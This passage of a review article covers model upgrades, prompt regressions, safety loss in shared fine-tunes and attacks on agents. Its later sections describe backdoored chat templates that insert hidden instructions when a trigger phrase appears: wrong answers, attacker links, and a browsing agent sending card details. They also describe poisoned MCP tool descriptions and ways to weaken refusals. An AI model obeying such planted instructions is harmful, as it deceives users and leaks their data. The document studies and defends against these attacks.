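Many failures involved requirements that the old prompts hadn't stated. When asked about a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 often didn't sort the results by date. Both new models sometimes misread a column called TIMES_LATE as being about time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't process. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI had warned developers that the model follows instructions more closely than its predecessors and infers fewer unstated rules.

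Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters consisted of a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format, asks the model to infer columns that the user only implies, and states what to return if there are no filters. With the new prompts, all tests passed on GPT-4.1. Tripathi and colleagues turned the experience into a procedure:

1. Run a set of migration tests on the new model and note the failures.
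2. Revise the prompts responsible for them.
3. Use the model maker's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Rerun the migration tests, and repeat the revisions until they all pass.
5. Run the application's ordinary regression tests. If any fail, add to the migration tests and start again.

The migration tests contain 110 questions at three levels of difficulty, based on hundreds of real workloads. The hardest questions include some that had failed in earlier migrations because they left something implicit.

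The return to 100% is encouraging, but revising the prompts until every test passes also fits them to those tests. A deployer would learn more from extra cases held back until the revisions are finished. The tests are also only as good as their expected answers. In two of the three examples in Tursio's new filter prompt, the date range runs backwards, from 2018 to 2009, so no record could match the resulting filters.

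Revising a prompt can also make a model perform worse. Commey tested Qwen 2.5 on answering from supplied documents and citing them properly. When he added some general rules to the user's message, successes fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. The same kind of addition can help with other tasks, so a deployer has to rerun the tests for every task that shares the prompt.

### Changes in format and security

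Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Code for logging in users and querying databases was mostly stable, but structured output was not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Some models added explanations although the prompt asked only for code. A person could easily cope with these changes, but they might crash a program that expects a fixed format.

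One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the next day it failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect Anthropic made an unannounced change. Chance is at least as good a possible explanation, since their results also varied between repeated runs on the same model. They also used Claude's website, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt and users can't select an exact model version.

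The experiment mainly tested a method. A deployer first writes a *production contract*, a list of measurable requirements. The deployer then groups the tests by type of risk, and a *compatibility gate* blocks an update if any group misses its target. For a programming assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest that at least 95% of database tests should pass, every structured output should be valid, and no security test should fail. Separate targets prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a security failure in another.

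Promptfoo, which makes software for testing prompts, reported a much larger security regression. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang writes that when a customer's agent moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, its resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%. Its failure rate thus rose almost fivefold, from 6% to 29%. The successful injections were in documents the agent had retrieved.

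Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally. This fits Tursio's experience with the same model, since a model that follows instructions literally may also follow an attacker's instructions. But this is one vendor's report on one customer, and it doesn't state how many attacks Promptfoo ran. The customer recovered with a filter on the agent's output, stricter limits on its tools and a revised system prompt. It is unclear how much each helped.

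Upgrading a model can change settings that a configuration leaves at their defaults. Zang notes that Google's default safety filters differ between Gemini models, and that some newer models block nothing unless the developer sets a threshold. A configuration that relies on the default could therefore lose a filter even if nobody edits it.

### Old instructions that newer models take too far

Model makers now expect developers to revise their prompts. Anthropic's *Migration guides* include a separate guide for each current model, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has a migration section. OpenAI advised developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family rather than a drop-in replacement, and to start with the smallest prompt that does the job. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that old prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help, and that this detail can make the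 newer model's answers mechanical.

Emphatic instructions are a common problem. Developers used to write lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because models underused their tools. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool when given such lines, and recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. Patsakis and colleagues found thousands of emphatic lines in public collections of vendor prompts, so anyone who copies from these collections is likely to copy some of them. Overusing a document search tool only wastes time, but overusing a tool that sends emails or changes records can do real damage.

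Old instructions to verify answers are still good advice, but Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work without being told. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends deleting these instructions because they lead the model to check too much.

Other old habits cause errors or refusals. Developers used to force a particular format by supplying the first words of the model's reply, but such requests have returned an error since the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that a prompt or skill that asks the model to write out its reasoning can trigger a refusal. If the developer has set up a fallback, the older Opus 4.8 then answers instead, which makes the problem harder to notice than an error.

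Safety text may also need different wording for different models. Anthropic offers developers at least four wordings of its instructions on children's medicine doses and asks them to copy the one for their model exactly. One wording adds that if someone mentions emotional distress and asks about a medicine's dose or limit, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress. A developer who changes models but keeps the old wording would no longer be using the text Anthropic recommends.

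Anthropic changes its own prompts in the same way. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic replaced a rule against writing code comments by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code, because the old rule was wrong for some projects and could conflict with users' requests. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a Product Compass newsletter article based on captured prompts, found a cut of about 70%, from 2,686 words to 830 on Opus with the memory feature on.

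Anthropic saw no measurable loss in its coding evaluations after the cut. This is good evidence that much of the text had become unnecessary for writing code. It is weaker evidence about the rare accidents that some of the old rules were meant to prevent, such as Anthropic's example of deleting files, because a coding test might well miss a small increase in them.

Some instructions are written to correct one model's habits. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which Willison reproduces, told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they were clearly relevant. Presumably GPT-5.5 had brought them up too often. Anyone who copies the line into another model's prompt may be correcting a fault that model doesn't have.

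These guides rarely include the data behind their advice. They are useful as lists of things to test, and Anthropic tells developers to recheck any technique it describes for one model before using it on another.

### Evidence that some behaviour carries over

Changing the model doesn't always have a large effect. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu et al., 2026) tested three open-weight models from different companies, giving each the same agent description, principles and three memories of resisting pressure. The agents then faced 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, and had to stick to the rules when somebody challenged their decision. Each model answered every dilemma five times.

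After the challenge, Gemma 4 31B followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. The pairwise differences between models were 0.7, 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The smallest was no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the 2.5-point difference only just exceeded what chance might produce. Switching to another company's model would plausibly change behavior more than an update within a family, so these small differences are evidence against assuming that every change of model is disruptive.

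The result is less reassuring when expressed as the rate of rule-breaking, which was 2.9% for Gemma and 6.2% for GLM. A deployer who moved from Gemma to GLM would see more than twice as many violations. The averages also don't give the regression rate, since the two models may fail on different dilemmas. Agents that choose from a list also have fewer ways to go wrong than agents that write their own emails or commands.

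Adding the shared description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, from the lowest of the three models to the highest, but had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. Those two seem to have behaved well because of their training and the rules in the task's system prompt, which stayed in place throughout. A deployer who saw the shared text work on Gemma would be wrong to credit it for GLM's good behaviour.

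Before the dilemmas, all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the agents about their intentions would not have revealed any of this.

The kind of text also matters. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which agents kept their memories through a model upgrade. Memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points depending on which way the notes moved between models.

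### What version pinning and test suites can do

A deployer can pin a model by requesting an exact version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, instead of an alias. This prevents the provider from swapping in a newer model unannounced and gives the deployer time to test before switching. Pinning also makes failures easier to trace, because the deployer can change one thing at a time.

To test a migration, a deployer runs the old prompt on the old model, the old prompt on the new model, and then the revised prompt on the new model. A deployer who follows OpenAI's advice to start afresh and skips the second run can't tell whether the model or the new wording caused a difference.

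Pinning a hosted model guarantees less than pinning a file by its hash, which fixes the exact contents. With a hosted model, deployers rely on the provider's promise that the model behind a version name won't change. That promise doesn't prevent serving bugs like those that affected Sonnet 4, and it may not cover hidden prompts or separate safety filters. A pinned model also keeps its weaknesses, and the pin stops working when the provider retires the model. Deployers who run open-weight models on their own hardware avoid most of these problems but have to maintain the system themselves.

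A fixed set of tests helps detect the effects of changes that pinning can't prevent. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases covering the main uses and known failures, which is few enough to run after every change. Deployers should record the prompt version and exact model name with each result. If they also run the tests regularly when they haven't changed anything, a sudden drop in scores may point to a problem on the provider's side. They need to repeat the runs to distinguish such a drop from chance.

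Small test sets can miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 1,000 requests, the chance that 200 randomly chosen cases include no failure is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. A deployer would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Tests aimed at a particular danger, such as deleting files, can find it with far fewer cases, but only if somebody has thought of that danger.

Old test cases also become less representative as users start asking for new things. The problem is worse for security, because attackers adapt to the model they are targeting. An injection that failed against the old model may be worth replaying, but its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new model will resist attacks written for it. After an upgrade, a deployer therefore needs to test with new attacks as well as the old ones.

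## Measurements of safety in reused fine-tunes

Anyone who downloads a fine-tune is running a model that a stranger has changed. That person may have wanted better code or better medical answers and never checked whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless data can weaken refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary instruction datasets. Researchers have since looked for the cause, and a few have begun to test the fine-tunes that people share.

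### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Companies usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Someone who fine-tunes it then supplies pairs of a request *x* and an answer *y*, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to raise

log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model would give that answer to that request. In a typical dataset, every request is harmless and every answer is helpful. No example calls for a refusal, so nothing in the training counts against an adjustment that makes refusals less likely. The model uses the same weights for every request. An adjustment that makes it readier to answer questions about cooking may therefore also make it readier to answer questions about poisons, and thousands of small adjustments add up.

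After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model still seems able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of Llama 3 8B, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates compliance from refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the activations far along the second direction and hardly at all along the first. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though it cites other researchers who believe that fine-tuning overwrites both directions in text models. In the terms that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for system prompts, the threshold for refusing rises while the ability to tell requests apart stays about the same.

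The measured loss of safety after fine-tuning depends on the training data and the test. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after training on school maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese after training on harmless Portuguese text as it did before. The model's compliance with adversarial prompts in English generally fell after training in other languages, so an English test would have missed the problem.

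### Three explanations and their evidence

One explanation is that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones to the model. A 2024 study by He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that produce similar activations to harmful ones, or similar *gradients*, meaning that they would change the weights in a similar way. Training on these examples weakened safety, and lists, bullet points and maths weakened it most. DataShield instead identifies open-ended questions with long answers as the harmful examples. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring methods, because uncorrected gradient scores tend to be higher for short answers even when those don't do more harm.

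Another explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights in a dangerous direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a copy of a model on harmful data and treated the resulting change in its weights as the "danger" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. Over the first 6 units of movement, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. This suggests that a model's weights can change somewhat before its refusals fail, so a short fine-tuning run that did no harm is weak evidence that a longer one will be safe. Pushing a model's weights along the danger direction also made it less safe, which supports a causal link.

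As a third explanation, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a model learns a stock refusal phrase as an isolated habit, which later training easily overwrites. They found that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while its replies to normal requests hardly ever shared an opening. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps.

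To test whether better refusals last longer, they trained some models on stock refusals and others on replies that explain why the particular request is harmful, then continued training both on harmless data. These are the shares of harmful requests that led to harmful answers:

| Model and safety data | Stock refusals, before and after | Explained refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | 49%, 75% | 29%, 59% |
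| Mistral 7B, SorryBench | 24%, 87% | 11%, 70% |

The models with explained refusals ended up safer mainly because they started out safer. Mistral's rate rose by about 60 percentage points with either kind of refusal, and Qwen's rose slightly more with explained ones. The form of a refusal may matter, but these results don't show that it is the main reason safety declines.

The explanations are compatible, since examples that resemble harmful data could also cause most of the drift. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of questions, once with answers written by people and once with answers the model itself had generated. Fine-tuning on the self-generated answers reduced safety far less, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss. The loss seems to depend on how far the new answers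 differ from what the model would have produced anyway.

### Harmless questions that the model would have refused

That difference is greatest when a model is trained to answer a harmless question it would have refused. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a model that unlearns such mistaken refusals also stops refusing requests it should refuse. They reworded harmless instructions so that the model was more likely to decline them, and kept the original harmless answers.

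Fine-tuning greatly weakened refusals only when the model initially refused many of the training examples and they contained no superficial cue that it could learn to ignore instead of changing its general behaviour. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused over 90% of the examples in each of two datasets. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the dataset with an obvious cue, and 69% after training on the one without. When there was no cue but the model initially refused few examples, it failed to refuse 11%. Each condition was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 69%.

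The researchers then built a larger dataset that met both conditions. They used a language model to rate replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On a standard set of such requests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary instruction data, 2.82 after training on the new dataset and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

A developer could easily miss this. A content filter flagged none of the new examples, and the model would have seemed normal in everyday use, refusing 3.5% of ordinary requests after fine-tuning compared with 3.0% before. But the researchers designed the data to have this effect. Real datasets on medicine or computer security may contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, but nobody has measured how often they meet both conditions. Ordinary data barely changed the safety of any of the three models tested, which is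 reassuring by comparison.

### Public fine-tunes on Hugging Face

Most of these experiments used fine-tunes that the researchers made themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi tested fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the four original models with one to two billion parameters that people had fine-tuned most often. They filtered these by their documentation, then chose a varied set by hand. The main comparison covers Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and a smaller one covers an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

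Few of the published models came with much information. A keyword search reduced the collection from 2,688 models to 1,298, and a language model then checked their *model cards*, the descriptions that publishers write. It found that 1,067 stated the task, 362 named the training data and 147 mentioned safety, which is 5.5% of the full collection. Only 65 covered the task, the method, the data and safety. The safety figure is generous, because a card could count by announcing that its author had removed the model's refusals.

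The safety score is the average share of unsafe requests and attacks that a model resisted across five benchmarks. It fell by an average of 4.9 points for the 1B Llama group, from 55.8 to 50.9, and by 2.3 points for the 27B Qwen group. It rose by 0.7 points for the small Qwen group and by 1.4 points for the 8B Llama group. Safety did not collapse overall, and the small models lost more in knowledge and reasoning, over 9 points in both groups. The small Qwen fine-tunes also refused far more harmless requests.

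The average loss of 4.9 points probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight "fine-tunes" in the Llama group is the base model from before Meta's safety training, and it scored 17.5 points below the reference. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Two others differ from the reference model by 18.3% in the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, exactly as much as the base model does, which suggests that their makers started from it. The remaining five lost an average of 0.9 points. For someone who downloads either of the two models apparently built on the base model, it makes little difference whether the model lost its safety training or never had any. One of them has "instruct" in its name, so a user could easily assume that it inherited the safety of Meta's instruct model.

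Models for writing code did worst as a group. These are the changes in safety score by type of training:

| Training | Change for each fine-tune, in points |
|---|---|
| Writing code | −3.1, −13.5, −13.3, −4.1 |
| Calling functions | −1.1, −5.7, +18.5 |
| Removing refusals | −1.9, +3.8, −6.4, −0.3 |
| Conversations labelled harmful | −2.7, +3.3 |
| Content safety | −14.2, +0.5, +11.9 |

There were only two to four models of each type, so this is weak evidence that code training is risky. The variation within types is more striking. One model trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, while a general instruction model whose card doesn't mention safety gained 6.2. A label or a safety note on the card is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

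Safety scores fell only slightly after refusal removal, and one such model scored safer than the original, which is a reason to doubt the measurements. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of a large sample. All the tested models also ran under the same system prompt, which told them to refuse unsafe requests and may have hidden some differences between them. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

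The averages also do not apply to Hugging Face as a whole, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Most of the models are far smaller than those in commercial products.

### What a single safety score can establish

Even a careful test of one fine-tune may be a poor guide to others made in the same way. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on two popular instruction datasets. They repeated each run with five random *seeds*, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Together with the runs on self-generated answers, this produced 150 models. They tested each model on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used another model to judge whether it had complied.

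In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Two developers could therefore publish scores of 73% and 82% even if their data and methods were equally safe. Scores also varied across repeated tests of a single model, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

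A downloaded fine-tune comes from one training seed, so a safety score measured on that file describes it. The score may not hold for the next version, even if the publisher uses the same data. A fair comparison of two training methods needs several runs of each. A useful model card would state how many times the publisher ran the test and how much the results varied.

Fine-tuning on the original datasets made both open models more compliant with unsafe requests, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The paper describes the Llama model as instruction-tuned but links to the base model, which has had no instruction training. If the experiments used that file, some of the increase may simply come from the model learning to answer questions. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became less compliant, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

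The choice of test can affect measured safety more than the seed does. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a public medical fine-tune of Llama 2 in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. The model refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time. A model card that reported only the refusals would be accurate but give a false sense of security.

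### Repairs after training

Someone who downloads a fine-tune can't filter its training data or protect its refusals during training, but can still change its weights. Han and Takahashi do this with a small adapter. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and subtract the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *v*. The adapter then changes selected weight matrices *W* in the fine-tune:

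W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of a layer's output that lies along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. At λ = 0.2, the part associated with harmful requests grows by 20%, which should make a refusal more likely. It also grows for harmless requests that produce some of the same signal, so the repair can cause needless refusals.

Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with two older repairs on the Llama 1B group. RESTA adds a set of weight changes meant to restore safety, and SafetyLock adjusts the activations while the model runs. These are the average changes in points:

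| Repair | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

SafetyLock's gain is the least useful of the three because it came with many more needless refusals. The new adapter reduced acceptance of harmless requests more on larger models. On the 27B Qwen group, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6 points. On the 8B Llama group, it raised safety by only 1.3 points and lowered acceptance by 4.4 points.

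The adapter may not have made the small Llama models safer at all. When Han and Takahashi scored the replies with each judge separately, leaving out two of the eight models, one judge's scores showed a gain of 12.1 points and the other two a loss of 0.1. They also didn't test the adapter against attacks that adapt to the model. Publishing such an adapter is also risky, because anyone can reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusals.

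Chhabra and colleagues try to reduce the side effects by changing only the part of each layer that is most active on harmful requests. They report a negligible change in needless refusals. In a preliminary test without this restriction, adding the original model's refusal direction to the medical fine-tune cut the success rate of the automated attack from 31% to 4%. Adding the fine-tune's own refusal direction cut it only to 25%, so the repair works better with access to the original model. These tests used Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which are now old models.

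### The original model's system prompt on a fine-tune

Deployers who switch to a fine-tune often keep the system prompt written for the original model. Nobody seems to have directly measured how this affects safety. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues studied prompt templates and safety after fine-tuning. A more direct test would run one deployed system prompt on an original model and on public fine-tunes of it, and compare each with the same model without the prompt. Fraser and colleagues list the system prompt among the factors that still need study.

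Han and Takahashi gave every model in their study of public fine-tunes the same safety instructions. Some fine-tunes still did much worse than their originals, so such instructions don't reliably make up for a loss of safety. But Han and Takahashi didn't test the models without the instructions, so their results can't show whether the instructions worked less well on the fine-tunes than on the originals.

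A reused system prompt may affect a fine-tune differently from the original model. A fine-tune that refuses less readily may need a stricter prompt to refuse as often as the original did. If its training data contained no system prompts, it may also have become worse at following them. But a fine-tune that already refuses too much, like several of the small Qwen models, could become unusable under a cautious prompt.

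The chat template can also affect how often a fine-tune gives harmful answers. Under an attack that manipulates word selection, the medical fine-tune gave harmful answers 1.4% of the time with its usual template and 18.4% without it. A deployer should therefore test a system prompt with the template the product will use. The deployer should also check where the template came from, since a publisher can ship an altered one with the weights. A signature on the model file can't replace testing, because it doesn't show how the model responds to a prompt.

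Suppose a prompt reduces harmful answers from 20% to 5% on the original model, and from 40% to 25% on the fine-tune. The reduction is 15 points on both, but with the prompt, the fine-tune still gives five times as many harmful answers as the original. A deployer who tested only the fine-tune, with and without the prompt, would see that the prompt helps but might not realize how much less safe the fine-tune is than the original. Testing both models with and without the prompt takes four runs and separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of changing the model.

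## Attack experiments with shared templates, tool descriptions and skills

Most of the artifacts in the experiments so far were written without harmful intent. In an attack experiment, researchers write or collect malicious ones, give them to a model or agent, and measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

### The trust each artifact exploits

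A chat template is a program, so it can add its own text to the model's input, where the text appears to be part of the deployer's instructions. Deployers tend to trust templates because they regard them as just formatting, and users never see the resulting input.

Models use tool descriptions as guidance for planning. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for finding and calling tools that other people supply. An agent connected to two suppliers reads both sets of descriptions together, usually before the user's first request. A hostile tool can therefore do harm without running, because its description can include a rule about how to use the other tools. Someone who connects a new tool expects its description to cover only that tool.

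Skills exist to direct the agent, so an instruction in one isn't suspicious in itself. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the danger to how users approve skills. A user approves a skill once, usually after reading little more than its description. The approval applies in every later session, even if the author changes the skill's contents. An author can also list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not.

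*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on tools in them to the same root cause, misplaced trust in whoever was giving the instructions. That is a fair summary, though the category is broad enough to fit almost any injection.

### Hostile chat templates

Two studies from February 2026 tested templates with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the models' weights alone and changed only the templates. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, the altered template T′ produces

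T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger, an ordinary polite phrase. When the altered template was used with the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Llama 3.1 70B answered one of the 500 questions correctly. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

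In the other conditions, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With the altered template and no trigger, the model receives the same text as with the original template, so any change in accuracy must be due to chance.

A second hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so in 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the page code and 67% when it was encoded. They never included the address without the hidden instruction.

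Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models in four *inference engines* (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the programs that load and run a model file. Success rates differed between engines by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, since each engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, it succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. The rate was only 19% with Qwen3-8B, mostly because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room to reason, not because it refused. In the successful runs, its reasoning explicitly gave priority to the planted instruction. In a demonstration with a mock shop, a browsing agent sent the customer's card details to the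 researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as usual.

Most of the defences that Fogel and colleagues tried made little difference. These defences mark or guard against text from users, web pages and tools, but the template puts its instruction in the system message. One defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on another benchmark, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

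### A backdoor that the model has to operate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, used a simpler design. Their template adds the same instruction to every system prompt, and the model itself has to notice the trigger. The models sorted short texts into categories, and the instruction told them to choose the attacker's category whenever a certain word appeared. These are the success rates on two of the five datasets:

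| Model | Film reviews (chance: 50%) | Product reviews (chance: 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 95.3% | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 99.6% | 47.3% |
| Mistral Small | 100% | 16.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 47.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 97.7% |

The chance level is above zero because some of the test texts belonged in the attacker's category anyway. The attack did no better than chance with Mistral Small on product reviews and with Phi-3.5 on film reviews.

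A high attack success rate can also be misleading. On a set of text messages, Mistral Small chose the attacker's category for 99.8% of messages with the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 77% to 52%, about chance level. It seems to have put nearly every message in the attacker's category, with or without the trigger, which a user would probably notice. Fogel and colleagues' design can't affect ordinary messages in this way because the hidden instruction is absent until someone uses the trigger.

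The last three models in the table ran on their providers' servers, where outsiders can't change the template, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt instead. Those results show how reliably the models follow a system prompt. The template attack itself wouldn't reach customers of a hosted model, because they don't download a template.

### Why tested weights can come with a hostile template

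A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weights match the developer's and pass a full set of safety tests, because it may come with a hostile template. Tests that use the developer's own template never run the hostile one. Even if the tests use the hostile template, the model receives normal input unless a test happens to include the trigger, and an attacker can choose a phrase that is common among the intended victims but unlikely to appear in a benchmark.

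The way people share models makes this harder to catch. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary hardware, packs the weights and the template into one file. Developers usually release the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions, so there may be no official GGUF file to compare against.

Hugging Face's automatic scans missed the altered templates in both studies. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, later removed them, and published a screenshot of one completed scan with no warnings. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contain only standard template commands and English sentences. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

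Asking a language model to inspect the templates didn't help much either. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 40 altered templates five times each, and it flagged them in 15 of the 200 checks. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do better.

Comparing a template line by line with the developer's version is more promising. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review. But many deployers change templates for good reasons, so a difference justifies reading the template but doesn't prove an attack.

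### Poisoned tool descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, ran the leading controlled study of hostile tool descriptions. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each, the agent had the genuine tools plus one poisoned tool, and a user made an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email. The attack succeeded if the agent used a genuine tool to do what the poisoned description wanted, for example reading a private key or changing an email's recipient. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. These are some of the results:

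| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 5.1% |

Attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had asked for worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. The agent still calls the tool the user expects, so there is less to arouse suspicion.

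Agents almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these cases as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, but a deployer would be unlikely to consider them safe.

Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The Qwen3 results partly support this, since turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four model sizes. But the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks far better than the much smaller Phi-4. Capability seems to matter less than whether a model has learned to treat tool descriptions as possibly malicious.

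The wording of the attack also strongly affects its success rate. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one standard way of emphasizing the planted text lowered the success rate for changed details from 47.7% to 6.4%, while another raised it to 53.7%. When the researchers moved injections from a benchmark for tool outputs into tool descriptions, almost none worked on Qwen3 8B. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was badly suited to the model or to the place where it appeared.

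All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) includes tests on two models specially trained to resist injection. Baseline attacks succeeded in at most 4% of 75 cases from MCPTox, but in up to seven of 18 cases (39%) in another, smaller set. Such training can apparently help a great deal, but it may not protect against attacks of a different style.

### Wording that changes which skill an agent finds and selects

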